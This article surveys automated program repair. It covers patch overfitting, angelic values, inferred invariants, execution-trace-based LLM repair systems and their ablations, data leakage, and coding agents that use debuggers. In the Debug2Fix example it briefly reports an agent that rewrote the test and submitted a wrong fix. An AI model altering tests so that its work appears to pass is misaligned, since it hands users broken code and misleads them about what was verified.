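After a correct patch, a test that used to pass should run much as it did before, while a test that used to fail should run differently. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a patch filter based on this idea. One example is Chart-15, a bug in a charting library that raised an exception when a program drew a pie chart without a dataset. A repair tool changed the drawing method to return immediately. The failing test and a related passing test both checked only that drawing raised no exception, so both passed with the patch. But the test that had passed before used to draw a chart and now drew nothing, which comparing its runs before and after the patch would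 reveal.

Their filter compares the sequence of statements in each run, not the values of variables. Comparing values could reject correct patches, as a bug from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SemLoc*, shows. The faulty function computes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. To avoid overflow, it should first subtract the largest number from every number in the list, but it adds it instead:

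```python
shifted = [x + m for x in xs]    # should be x - m
```

For the inputs 0 and 1, the shifted values are 1 and 2 instead of −1 and 0. Shifting every input by the same amount doesn't affect the probabilities, so the test still passes even though the shifted values are wrong. Only large inputs, such as 1,000 and 1,001, cause an overflow. The correct patch runs the same lines but changes the shifted values in all these tests, including those that passed.

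When no test covers an input, nobody has specified whether the old result was right. The faulty February function returns 29 for both 2000 and 2100. Requiring a patch to return 29 for 2000 correctly rejects patch B, but requiring 29 for 2100 rejects both B and the correct patch, C. A system that required both old answers would accept only patch A, which still has the original bug.

Xiong and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating whether each new input would pass or fail. They run the faulty program on the input and check whether the run looks more like a passing test or a failing one. This can work when a bug changes the path through the program, for example by raising an exception in the middle of a loop. In the February function, the years 1900, 2000, 2024 and 2100 all follow the same path. The test for 2024 passes and the one for 1900 fails, so the path can't be used to predict the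 results for the other two. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the oracle problem, the lack of a general way to know the right answer for a new input.

Generated tests have the same weakness if the generator runs the faulty program and records whatever it returns as the expected result. For 2100, such a test would expect 29. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) presents UnsatGuided, which discards generated tests that contradict the programmers' tests. UnsatGuided would probably keep the test for 2100, because patch A passes both that test and the three original ones.

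Yu and colleagues distinguish regressions, like patch B's new error for 2000, from incomplete fixes, like patch A's old error for 2100. They added generated tests to Nopol and tried it on 224 Defects4J bugs. The tests helped with regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but helped very little with incomplete fixes. One would expect this from a rule that treats the old program's behaviour as correct.

### Values that a variable must take

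Some older repair systems worked out what a value inside a program should have been by forcing different values into the running program until the failing test passed. A value that makes the test pass is called an angelic value. *Automatic Repair of Buggy If Conditions and Missing Preconditions with SMT* (2014), an early paper on Nopol, describes it as chosen by "an omniscient angel". The technique came from research on fault localization, which had used it to find suspicious lines.

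To repair an `if` condition, Nopol takes three steps:

1. It runs the failing tests with the condition forced to true and then to false, and notes which value makes each test pass.
2. It runs the whole test suite and records the variables available at that line. For tests that already pass, it also records the value the condition took.
3. It gives these records to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical requirements. The solver looks for a new condition that produces the required value in every run.

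For the February function, the requirements would be:

| Test | Value of `year % 4 == 0` | Value required | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | false | false | recorded in a passing test |
| 2024 | true | true | recorded in a passing test |
| 1900 | true | false | forcing false makes the test pass |

Here the log does constrain the solver, which can't return a condition that breaks any of these requirements. But patches A, B and C all meet the three requirements, because the requirements come from the same three tests. An angelic value turns a test's expected result into a requirement on a line inside the program. It can show where a patch might go, but it adds no information about 2000 or 2100.

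The method did fix real bugs. In a Java method that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the condition `u * v == 0` was meant to check whether either number was zero, but the product can also overflow and wrap around to zero, as it does when both numbers are 65,536. Nopol replaced the condition with `u == 0 || v == 0`.

Nopol keeps the search small by forcing the same value every time a test reaches the condition. If a loop reaches it three times, Nopol tries only two of the eight possible sequences of true and false. According to the survey *Program Repair* (2022), a system called Angelix instead used symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of some of its values. This let it find required values for several places at once and repair bugs that need changes to several lines.

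A language model can use angelic values too. Parasaram and colleagues added them to some prompts, listing the values that variables should have when the function ends. Across 157 Python bugs, this raised Llama 3 70B's average chance of writing a passing patch by 36% in relative terms, compared with 8% for ordinary recorded values. For GPT-3.5, the gains were 8% and 3%. But the researchers couldn't get tools that compute angelic values to work on these bugs, so they took the values from the developers' corrected programs, which a real repair system wouldn't have.

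### Properties that must hold

A requirement can also be a general property, for example that a sum of squares is never negative. A property that always holds at a certain point in a program is called an invariant. Programmers rarely write invariants down, so researchers have tried to infer them from traces. The best-known tool is Daikon. According to *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), it records values while a program's tests run, compares them with a list of property templates, and reports the properties most likely to hold in future runs.

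*Invariant-based Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2023) proposes inferring one set of properties that successful runs need and another linked to the bug. The system refines both sets through program analysis and uses them to guide the repair and judge the patches. Al-Bataineh built a version for performance bugs, where a program gives the right answer too slowly.

The usefulness of inferred properties depends on the runs they came from. From the two passing February tests, a tool might infer that the result is always 28 or 29, which is true, but the faulty run for 1900 satisfies it too. The tool might also infer that the year is always at least 2023. The run for 1900 violates that property, but the property is unrelated to the bug.

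Yang and colleagues have a language model write the properties instead. Their system, SemLoc, turns each one into a check at a particular point in the program and records which tests violate it. For the softmax function, the model proposed that no shifted value should be positive:

```python
all(y <= 0 for y in shifted)
```

All four tests violate this property, including the two that pass, so it looks like a bad rule from the test results alone, although it describes the fault exactly. SemLoc therefore has the model rewrite the line so that the property holds, then reruns the tests, and all four pass.

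On 809 real Python bugs, violations of the model's properties placed the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for properties inferred by Daikon. The full system, SemLoc, which also uses the model's own list of suspicious lines, reached 81.4%, about the same as a model given the same information in a single question (82.0%). So writing properties didn't help the model find more faults, but it made the answers easier to check. For 68.4% of its top answers, SemLoc also had a patch that passed the tests, and 93.6% of those answers named the right line. By comparison, answers to which the models assigned at least 90% confidence were right 84.1% of the time.

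Yang and colleagues point out that passing the tests still doesn't prove the property is true. A wrong calendar rule could lead to patch B here, as it could in a proof.

### What it takes to tell A, B and C apart

The rules give these verdicts on the three patches:

| Rule | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the log for 1900 | accept | accept | accept |
| Give the condition its required value in all three tests | accept | accept | accept |
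| Keep the old answer for 2000 | accept | reject | accept |
| Keep the old answer for 2100 | accept | reject | reject |
| Follow the calendar rule | reject | reject | accept |

Only the calendar rule singles out patch C, and no trace of the faulty function contains that rule, so someone has to supply it, though not necessarily as a formula. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) lists possible sources of the right answer: an existing assertion, a new test written from the requirements, a reference implementation, or a human reviewer.

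*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) describes a system that narrows down candidate patches by asking developers questions about the patched programs. In the February example, two questions would be enough, one about 2000 and one about 2100. Recorded values could help choose such questions by showing where two patches behave differently, but the developer would still have to answer them.

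### How TraceRepair uses its log

TraceRepair records its log once, by running the failing tests on the faulty program. It then uses the log as follows:

1. A language model writes several patches under each of three strategies. The defensive strategy looks for missing null checks, boundary checks and fallbacks. The causal strategy looks for the reason a wrong value arose. The semantic strategy compares the code with its comments, documentation and other requirements.
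2. TraceRepair builds and tests the patches, scores them 0, 1 or 2, and keeps the best one from each strategy.
3. Model instances using the other strategies criticize each of these patches. They see the faulty code, the log, the reasoning behind the patch, and the build or test failure. They explain what may have gone wrong and suggest what to try next.
4. The model rewrites the whole method using the log and the criticism. The new version replaces the old one, even if it does worse.
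5. After three rounds without success, another instance acts as a judge. It reads the log and a summary of each remaining patch, then writes one last version for TraceRepair to test.

Suppose a patch for Compress-26 changes the subtraction. It builds but fails the test, so it scores 1. A critic can point out that the log shows the loop stopping before that line, and suggest handling the case where `skip` returns 0. The next version can then read the remaining bytes instead. The log is useful here because it keeps the model from spending every round on the wrong line.

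But the critic is a language model "rather than a formal consistency checker", as Wu and colleagues put it. It may misread the log or miss a contradiction, and the model rewriting the patch may not follow its advice. TraceRepair's algorithm doesn't prevent a patch from conflicting with the recorded values, whereas Nopol's solver can't return a condition that conflicts with them.

The scores are of little use to the critics. The process ends when a patch scores 2, so the critics only receive patches that scored 0 or 1. A patch that fails one test gets the same score as one that fails a hundred. TraceRepair breaks ties by the length of the model's explanation, which is very weak evidence that a patch is better.

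Wu and colleagues describe the last step slightly differently in their pseudocode and text. In the pseudocode, TraceRepair falls back on an earlier patch only if the judge produces no usable code, but in the text it also does so when the judge's version fails. The difference hardly matters, because all the earlier patches have already failed and retesting one would normally help only if a test was flaky.

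The acceptance rule matters much more. If the model's first patch for February is patch A, it scores 2 and TraceRepair returns it without sending it to a critic. The system may not try the remaining strategies either. The log can affect how the model writes a patch and how it revises one that fails, but TraceRepair can't use the log to reject a patch that passes. Most correct fixes never reached the critics. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 326 of the 392 correct fixes came from the first step.

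A critic that saw only the log for 1900 would have had no reason to reject patch A anyway. The different strategies might have been more useful. If one had produced patch A and another patch C, the patches' different results for 2100 would have shown that the tests left some behavior unspecified. TraceRepair saves time by stopping at the first passing patch, but it cannot make that comparison.

### Recording a new trace after each failed patch

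Values logged from the faulty program apply to the patched program only until the run reaches the first changed line. After that, the values may differ, and a model that has only the old log must work them out.

Suppose a patch to February's leap-year check replaces `year % 4` with `year % 400`. The test for 1900 now passes, but the one for 2024 fails, because 2024 divided by 400 leaves a remainder of 24. The 2024 test passed on the faulty program, and TraceRepair traces only the tests that failed, so its log has no entry for 2024. The critic would have the new test failure but not the value that caused it.

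That value is easy to work out, but the values in Math-79 are harder. Changing only the total to `long` doesn't fix the overflow, but a critic with only the log from before the change might reasonably conclude that it does. A trace of the patched program would correct this mistake by showing that the total is still negative.

If a patch runs but fails a test, DynaFix traces the patched program and asks the model to revise it. The prompt contains the new trace and the earlier patches with their test results. If a patch fails to compile or stops with a fatal error, DynaFix discards it and returns to the original code. DynaFix allows up to five patches in each sequence of patches and starts at most seven sequences per bug.

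The prompt includes what the model has already tried but leaves out the earlier traces, so it doesn't directly show how the last change affected the values. Huang and colleagues suggest showing the differences between consecutive traces as a future improvement. In the Math-79 example, those differences would make it obvious that changing the type of the total did not change its value.

Most of DynaFix's correct fixes were first attempts, but 50 of 236 with GPT-4 and 65 of 186 with GPT-4o came after at least one revision. More than half of the revision sequences that led to these fixes included a step that didn't reduce the number of failing tests. That number alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which patches were worth revising.

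More than 90% of the revision sequences still either ended with a patch that didn't compile or reached the limit of five. Huang and colleagues didn't test the same loop with the original trace reused each time, so some of the 50 or 65 revised fixes may have come from the test results and extra attempts rather than the new traces.

DynaFix accepts patches by the same rule as TraceRepair, so it would also stop searching at patch A. A trace of patch A on 1900 would show the program taking a branch written for that one year, which might make a reviewer suspicious. But neither system records a trace of a patch that has passed.

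## Do repair systems built around traces fix more bugs because of the traces?

TraceRepair, DebugRepair and DynaFix all fix many more bugs than their language models fix alone. But these systems also give the model extra attempts, test results or criticism of its failed patches, so the higher counts don't show that the traces were responsible. Better evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system, run it again and see how many fixes it loses.

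*TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth system with an ablation. The system repairs Python programs that a model has just written. One agent adds print statements, a second reads their output and plans a repair, and a third rewrites the program. The agents can do this up to five times.

| System | Model | Test set | Fixed without traces | Fixed with traces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
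| TraceRepair | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 255 Java bugs | 154 | 177 | 9 points |
| DebugRepair | GPT-3.5 | 483 Java bugs | 165 | 224 | 12 points |
| DynaFix | GPT-4o | 255 Java bugs | 71 | 100 | 11 points |
| TraceCoder | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,140 Python tasks | 78.5% | 89.0% | 11 points |

The Java bugs come from Defects4J, and each lies within a single function. The Java rows show the number of correct patches, while the Python row shows the number of programs that pass the benchmark's tests.

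All four systems gained 9 to 12 percentage points, more than most models gained from having a trace added to the prompt. This is good evidence that traces help these systems, although some of the gains probably include the effects of other things the researchers removed along with the traces.

### Traces or more attempts?

DynaFix has the cleanest ablation because every version had the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the 255 bugs in four ways, each time allowing up to 35 patches per bug:

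| | Independent attempts | Revising failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 70 | 71 |
| With traces | 87 | 100 |

DynaFix's comparison allows the same number of patches with and without traces, which partly meets Adnan and Kuhn's call for equal budgets, though prompts with traces are longer. Independent attempts with a trace fixed 17 more bugs than the same number of attempts without one. Revising failed patches added one fix without traces and 13 with them. Those 13 fixes could come from DynaFix's new traces, the test results or a combination of the two.

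The versions without traces may have been weak baselines. The independent attempts used only the code, with no error message. Adding test results then fixed just one more bug, which is odd given how much a failing test and its message helped the models that Campos and colleagues tested.

A second DynaFix experiment did include the error message from the start. Of all 483 single-function bugs, GPT-4o fixed 63 from the code alone, 72 with the error message and 102 with a trace. Of 347 bugs spread over several functions, it fixed 8 from the code alone, 13 with the error message and 15 with a trace, so the trace had hardly any advantage over the error message on these bugs.

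The full system fixed 186 of the 483 bugs, almost three times as many as the 63 that GPT-4o fixed from the code alone. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the traces, because GPT-4o almost certainly had far fewer than 35 attempts per bug when it fixed those 63. With 35 attempts per bug, it had fixed 70 of just 255 of these bugs, also from the code alone.

Huang and colleagues also removed one kind of runtime information at a time. DynaFix lost 15 of its 100 fixes without variable values, 14 without the branches taken, and 9 without method calls. These losses add up to 38, more than the 29 it lost without any runtime information, so some bugs apparently needed more than one kind.

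### When the parts of a system overlap

With DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceRepair correctly fixed 392 of 673 Defects4J bugs. Wu and colleagues ran their ablation on 255 of them. They removed the traces, the debate (the rounds in which model instances criticize failed patches), or both:

| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 102 | 154 |
| With traces | 158 | 177 |

Traces added 56 fixes to the plain model but only 23 when the debate was already in use. The debate added 52 fixes without traces and 19 with them. If the two had helped with entirely different bugs, the full system would have fixed about 210. It fixed fewer, so for many bugs either one was evidently enough.

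The figure of 23 is the better estimate of what TraceRepair would lose without its traces. A net gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance unless the two versions fixed very different sets of bugs.

The 56 is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't say how many attempts the plain model had. TraceRepair can call its model 40 times per bug, so if the plain model had only one attempt, some of the gain came from trying again. In DebugRepair's experiments, the older DeepSeek-V3 fixed 82 of the 255 single-function bugs in the same version of Defects4J, probably with 32 attempts per bug. A newer model's score of 102 could therefore also come from many attempts, but this is only a guess.

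In DebugRepair, the parts depend on each other instead. GPT-3.5 fixed 142 bugs alone and 224 as part of DebugRepair, with a limit of 32 patches per bug in both cases. Wu and colleagues, a different team from TraceRepair's, then removed each main part of DebugRepair in turn:

| Part removed | Correct fixes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and using traces | 165 | 59 |
| Cutting down the failing test | 164 | 60 |
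| Writing variants of a patch that passes | 173 | 51 |

The losses add up to 170, about twice the 82 fixes the whole system added, so we can't treat the 59 as the traces' share of the gain.

The version that recorded traces from the full test did no better than the version with no traces. So the traces seem to have been useful only after DebugRepair shortened the test. The model also reads the shortened test, while the version without traces relied only on the error symptoms, so some of the 59 may be due to the shortened test rather than the traces.

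Stronger models gained more from DebugRepair as a whole. It added 21 fixes for Qwen2.5-7B, 71 for Qwen2.5-32B and 140 for DeepSeek-V3, which went from 155 to 295. Stronger models might make better use of traces, but the ablation used only GPT-3.5, so the extra fixes could also have come from DebugRepair's other parts.

### Programs that a model has just written

TraceCoder's ablation separates the effect of the traces from that of the repair loop more clearly. On BigCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 53.8% of the tasks on its first attempt. A repair loop given only test failures raised this to 75.1%, adding the planning agent raised it to 78.5%, and adding the traces raised it to 89.0%. The traces therefore account for about 11 of the 35 percentage points gained, and retrying with test failures accounts for about 21.

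According to the paper's abstract, the iterative repair process "alone" produced a relative gain of 65.61%. That figure covers the whole rise from 53.8% to 89.0%, including any gain from the traces. When the repair process used only test failures, the relative gain was about 40%.

The traces may help other models less. Huang and colleagues ran the ablation only with Gemini, the model that gave TraceCoder its largest lead on this benchmark. TraceCoder beat Self-Debugging, a repair loop that uses test results but no traces, by 11 points with Gemini, 6 with DeepSeek-V3 and 1 with Qwen-Plus.

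On ClassEval, where the model has to write a whole class, Gemini solved 82% of the tasks with TraceCoder. It solved 54% with six fresh attempts and 58% with 15, which used about as many tokens as TraceCoder.

This is a much wider gap than Adnan and Kuhn found between traces and resampling, but the fresh attempts got no feedback, while TraceCoder was given its failures on the same tests used to score it. Self-Debugging got the same kind of feedback and solved 61%. TraceCoder's remaining lead of 21 points could come from its traces, its record of failed repairs or its rollback to the best earlier version. No ablation on ClassEval separates these effects.

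### Why the headline counts don't compare

TraceRepair and DebugRepair both report 224 correct fixes with GPT-3.5, but 29 of TraceRepair's fixes were for bugs that needed changes in several functions. DebugRepair's fixes were all for single-function bugs, of which TraceRepair fixed 195.

However, DebugRepair returns a set of passing patches, and a bug seems to count as fixed if any of them is correct, while TraceRepair returns only one patch. When DebugRepair also stopped at its first passing patch, it fixed 173 bugs.

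The strongest rival to these systems is ReinFix, which retrieves similar past fixes for the model to draw on. Its count depends heavily on the model and on which bugs are included:

| Model used by ReinFix | Single-function bugs | All bugs tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 213 | 241 |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 | not given |

With GPT-3.5, ReinFix fixed 241 bugs to TraceRepair's 224. DynaFix's best count, 236, came from GPT-4. With GPT-4o, the model ReinFix used, DynaFix fixed 186 single-function bugs to ReinFix's 245. Only DebugRepair beat ReinFix, by 224 to 213 with GPT-3.5 and by 295 to 236 with DeepSeek-V3. The second lead is more convincing because it is much larger and DebugRepair's team ran ReinFix themselves instead of copying its published score.

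Scores copied from earlier papers can be badly misleading. TraceRepair fixed 224 of the 673 bugs its team tested. The score listed for ChatRepair, an earlier system that sends test failures back to the model but uses no traces, is 162, which the ChatRepair paper reports out of only 337 bugs. On the older part of Defects4J, ChatRepair fixed 114 bugs and TraceRepair fixed 110. TraceRepair's whole lead comes from the newer part, where ChatRepair's score covers only bugs with one-line fixes.

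The systems also differ in how many samples they can generate per bug. TraceRepair's paper gives the limit as 500 for ChatRepair and 40 for TraceRepair, while DynaFix's paper puts ChatRepair's limit at 200. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their main table compares published configurations and isn't a controlled experiment.

### Bugs the model may already know

The Defects4J fixes have long been public, so a model may have seen them in training and merely reproduce them. This problem, called data leakage, can inflate every count of fixed bugs on the benchmark.

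Leakage is less of a problem for an ablation, because the versions with and without traces use the same model, so both can draw on any fixes it has memorized. Leakage could even hide some of the benefit of traces, since a model that has memorized a fix can produce it without a trace.

To test TraceRepair on newer bugs, Wu and colleagues collected 21 from three Java projects, all fixed between September 2023 and December 2025. They ran five methods on them with GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021:

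| Method | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| TraceRepair | 10 |
| ChatRepair (test feedback, no traces) | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 4 |
| InspectCoder (the model uses a debugger) | 3 |
| A prompt with a trace added | 1 |

TraceRepair's lead over ChatRepair is too small to mean much. Even if TraceRepair fixed all eight of ChatRepair's bugs and two more, the methods would differ on only two bugs, and if they were equally good, both bugs would favor the same method half the time. TraceRepair's lead over the trace prompt is much stronger evidence, because a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time if those two methods were equally good. So putting a trace in the prompt is not enough to match TraceRepair, at least with GPT-3.5.

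Nobody ran TraceRepair without its trace on these bugs, so the test doesn't show that the trace was responsible for the lead. The debate and the extra attempts might explain it. The test also doesn't show that a trace makes a prompt worse, since a drop from four fixes to one could easily be chance.

The results on the newer bugs also don't show how many of TraceRepair's 392 fixes with DeepSeek-V3.2 came from the model's memory, because TraceRepair ran on those bugs only with GPT-3.5 and the older DeepSeek-Coder. With DeepSeek-Coder, it fixed 6 of the 21 newer bugs, compared with 2 for the model alone.

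DynaFix's tests on newer bugs are slightly larger but also inconclusive. On 44 bugs, DynaFix fixed 26 and ReinFix fixed 21, both with GPT-4 (p = 0.23). On 29 later bugs, they fixed 18 and 15 respectively, both with GPT-4 Turbo (p = 0.45). Neither difference was statistically significant.

DebugRepair used HumanEval-Java to check for data leakage and fixed 153 of its 163 bugs, compared with ChatRepair's 130. The benchmark came out after GPT-3.5's training data ended, but its problems are Java translations of the 2021 HumanEval problems with bugs added. GPT-3.5 may well have seen the original problems and their solutions.

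### The same bugs in rewritten code

Rewriting the code, as Daxerer and colleagues did with their LeetCode programs, also makes a model's memory less useful. Huang and colleagues tested DynaFix and ReinFix on 467 Defects4J bugs in code that other researchers had rewritten this way. With DeepSeek-V3.2, DynaFix fixed 214 bugs and ReinFix fixed 162. With GPT-4o, DynaFix fixed 156 and ReinFix fixed 135.

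ReinFix had been well ahead on the original versions of the same bugs:

| | Fixed in original code | Fixed in rewritten code | Fixed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaFix | 180 | 156 | 113 |
| ReinFix | 237 | 135 | 108 |

After the code was rewritten, DynaFix kept 63% of its original fixes and ReinFix kept 46%. A trace still shows a negative sum of squares after someone renames the variable, so it makes sense that a system with traces would cope better. But ReinFix looks for past fixes in similar-looking code, and it found far fewer close matches after the rewriting. DynaFix's advantage may be partly due to ReinFix's retrieval getting worse.

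DynaFix also fixed 43 bugs in the rewritten code that it had missed in the original. Rewriting seldom makes a bug easier to fix, so chance probably explains many of these fixes, and it must also explain some of the fixes DynaFix lost. Running DynaFix without traces on the rewritten code would have shown more directly whether the traces limited those losses.

### When nobody supplies the location

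All three Java systems are usually given the bug's location, which makes the repair much easier. TraceRepair and DebugRepair get the faulty line, and DynaFix gets the faulty function.

DynaFix fixed 68 bugs in the older part of Defects4J when it relied on a standard fault localization tool. When given the right function, it fixed 100 with GPT-4o and 114 with GPT-4. Supplying the function therefore added at least 32 fixes, slightly more than the 29 that traces added in the ablation.

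TraceRepair lost fewer fixes than ThinkRepair, which doesn't use traces, when the tools were given only the faulty method instead of the exact line. The number of bugs TraceRepair fixed fell from 177 to 171 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 94 to 84 with GPT-3.5, while ThinkRepair's fell from 98 to 80. Wu and colleagues credit the traces with helping the model find the faulty part of the method. That is plausible, but DeepSeek-V3.2 may also be good at finding it by reading the code, and the team didn't run TraceRepair without traces in this setting.

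A coding agent can gather its own evidence by searching the project and running tests. Huang and colleagues compared DynaFix with two such agents on 388 bugs, using GPT-4o and supplying the bug's location to all three:

| System | Correct fixes | Model calls per bug | Tokens per bug | Time per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaFix | 112 | 13 | 96,000 | 586 seconds |
| RepairAgent | 108 | 36 | 312,000 | 3,084 seconds |
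| SWE-agent | 90 | 26 | 302,000 | 201 seconds |

DynaFix fixed only four more bugs than RepairAgent, but it used less than a third of the tokens and took about a fifth of the time. SWE-agent was the fastest, but Huang and colleagues had to adapt it to Defects4J because it was designed to resolve GitHub issues.

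## Does an interactive debugger help a coding agent more than simply running the code?

TraceRepair and DynaFix follow fixed rules about when to record a run and show it to the model, whereas a coding agent decides this itself. The agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool and reads the output until it submits a patch. In a whole repository, it usually has to find the faulty code as well as fix it.

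Most agents gather evidence through a shell, a text interface to the operating system. They search files, run tests, write short scripts and add print statements. An interactive debugger instead lets an agent pause the program and step through it.

Garg and Huang (2026), in *Debug2Fix*, compare the two on a bug in Faker, a Python library that generates made-up data. The library crashed when a user asked for a random date with an end point of one week ago. It should have subtracted a week from the current time, but `_safe_now()`, a method deep in the library, returned 1 January 1970. An agent with a shell repeatedly added print statements without finding the cause, then rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix. An agent with a debugger set a breakpoint in the test, stepped through the code and saw `_safe_now()` return the 1970 date.

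One print statement in `_safe_now()` would have shown the same date, but the debugger let the agent follow the run to that method without guessing where to print. Garg and Huang chose this example to illustrate their own system, so we can't tell from it how often that advantage matters.

### Early results with pdb

Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *debug-gym*, tested agents with and without the Python debugger `pdb`. The basic agent could open files, rewrite lines and run the tests, but it had no shell. A second agent also had `pdb` from the start, and a third got it only after five rewrites. Each run ended after 50 steps or 10 rewrites. These are the average results of three runs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues:

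| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-4o's small drop is within the normal variation between its runs. The other three models, all capable of extended reasoning, gained much more than variation between runs could explain.

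The basic agent was a weak baseline, though. Without the debugger, o1-preview solved about half as many issues as GPT-4o, although it was clearly better at debug-gym's simple programming exercises (90.5% against 76.4%). Apart from Claude, the models tended to rewrite code without exploring first, and each run ended after ten rewrites. The debugger let them investigate without using up rewrites. It can also display source code and evaluate any Python expression, so it provided much of what a shell would have.

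Claude used an interactive debugger on a small shopping-cart program. A test expected a total of 10.225 to round to 10.23, which Python 3's rounding doesn't do. Claude entered `p round(10.225, 2)` in the debugger, saw the problem and switched to another rounding method. It could have typed the same expression at an ordinary Python prompt.

### When the model loses track of the session

The effect of a debugger command depends on what came before it, whereas a shell command such as a file search works the same way whenever an agent runs it. After a crash, for example, `pdb` enters post-mortem mode, where the programmer can look at the final values, but setting a breakpoint does nothing useful because the program is no longer running.

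*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often gave commands that didn't fit the state of the session, and that the debugger's long output confused them. The paper introduces a layer of software between the model and `pdb` that tracks the session's state, blocks invalid commands, shortens the output, and reminds the model where the program has stopped. One agent uses this layer to diagnose the bug, and another writes the patch.

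They tested the system on 607 faulty programs that Qwen2.5-Max had written for BigCodeBench tasks:

| Method | Programs fixed |
|---|---|
| InspectCoder | 67.9% |
| InspectCoder, with the model imagining the debugger's replies | 58.9% |
| SWE-agent, using a shell | 51.4% |
| InspectCoder, with direct access to `pdb` | 25.7% |

Direct access to the debugger was far worse than having no debugger. The paper's text puts the loss from removing the layer at only 5.44%, but its results table shows a 42-point drop, which fits the overall pass rates printed beside it.

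The real debugger added nine points over the imagined one. Part of its value came from letting the agent try out a fix while the program was paused. In one case, a program crashed when it tried to convert the contents of `T1` to integers. The agent stopped just before that line and printed `T1`, which turned out to be a tuple inside another tuple. It flattened `T1` in the paused program and let the run continue, and the test passed. The agent proposed a patch only after that. When Wang and colleagues (not the team that trained models on traces) removed the ability to make such changes, the share of programs fixed fell by four points. It fell by seven points when they removed inspection at breakpoints.

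The comparison with SWE-agent is weaker evidence about debuggers. SWE-agent's editing commands often damaged the file, especially when replacing several lines at once, and it then spent steps repairing the damage. It was also built for large repositories, while each of these tasks came with one faulty program and a detailed description of what it should do.

### Giving the debugger to a second agent

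Debug2Fix also keeps the main agent from using the debugger directly. The main agent sends a failing test and a question, such as "What is the value of X at line Y?", to a subagent, a second copy of the model with its own instructions and tools. The subagent can read code and use the debugger for up to 25 steps, but it can't edit files. It returns an answer along with the values it saw and where it saw them.

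A single tool starts the session by building the project, launching the test, attaching the debugger and setting the first breakpoints. In early trials, Garg and Huang used a separate tool for each step, and the agent kept running into timeouts and steps happening out of order.

Models didn't always call the subagent, so Garg and Huang added an edit lock, which stops the main agent from changing any file until it has called the subagent at least once. They compared four setups on 186 Java bugs:

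| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a shell | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger tools added directly | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugging subagent added | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent and edit lock | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Sonnet's drop with direct access is odd because the losses seem to have come from bugs on which it never used the debugger. It seems to have used the debugger on only 17 bugs, and it solved 14 of those, three more than it had without the debugger. The longer list of tools may have hurt its performance, or the drop may be partly due to chance, since each setup ran only once.

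The best setup beat the plain shell agent by 10 to 13 points, and most of that gain appeared only with the edit lock. The lock makes the model use the debugger, but also makes it investigate before editing. Garg and Huang didn't test an agent that had to run the failing test in the shell before its first edit, or one with a subagent that had a shell instead of a debugger. Either agent might have produced some of the same gain.

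In a sample of GPT-5's runs, about a third of the questions were about which exception was raised, which assertion failed, or where an exception came from. The output of an ordinary test run often shows this. Other questions were about particular values, which a debugger is well suited to finding.

Garg and Huang examined 50 bugs that GPT-5 failed to fix even though it called the debugging subagent. In 18 cases, the debugger session never started, usually because of a build problem. In 17, the subagent answered correctly, but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix.

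The increase in token use varied a lot between models. With the subagent and lock, GPT-5 used nearly three times as many tokens as the plain shell agent, enough for two more attempts at each bug. Sonnet used only about 13% more, because its main agent needed fewer tokens when the subagent did some of the work.

When run without the lock on 400 newer Python issues, GPT-5 called the subagent for 61% of them and gained 5.0 points. Haiku called it for 33% and gained 4.2, while Sonnet called it for only 8% and gained 0.8. Daxerer and colleagues found similarly low use in their fault-finding experiment, where agents with optional tools used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs and mostly just ran code.

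Another answer to this reluctance is a simpler debugger. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works on whole functions instead of single lines. A basic agent using it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified at $1.28 per task. Adding it to existing agents increased the number of tasks they solved by between 6.2% and 18.5%.

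### Diagnosis before the patch

In Garg and Huang's system, each bug comes with a failing test, or the agent has to write one. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bug report alone. An agent can try to reproduce the bug by writing a test, but that test may cover only part of the problem.

Replacing the agent's own tests with tests from any of three advanced generators lowered the number of issues it solved, out of 100, from 74 to between 71 and 73. In one Django issue, the admin site showed Chinese text as codes such as `\u4e2d` on both an editable form and a read-only page. A test generator wrote a test for the form, and the agent fixed only the form.

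SWE-Doctor therefore treats the tests as starting points for an investigation:

1. A model lists the separate requirements in the bug report and writes a failing test for each.
2. A debugging agent runs each test and looks for the cause. It records the suspected location, the path from the fault to the failure, the values it saw, and a possible fix.
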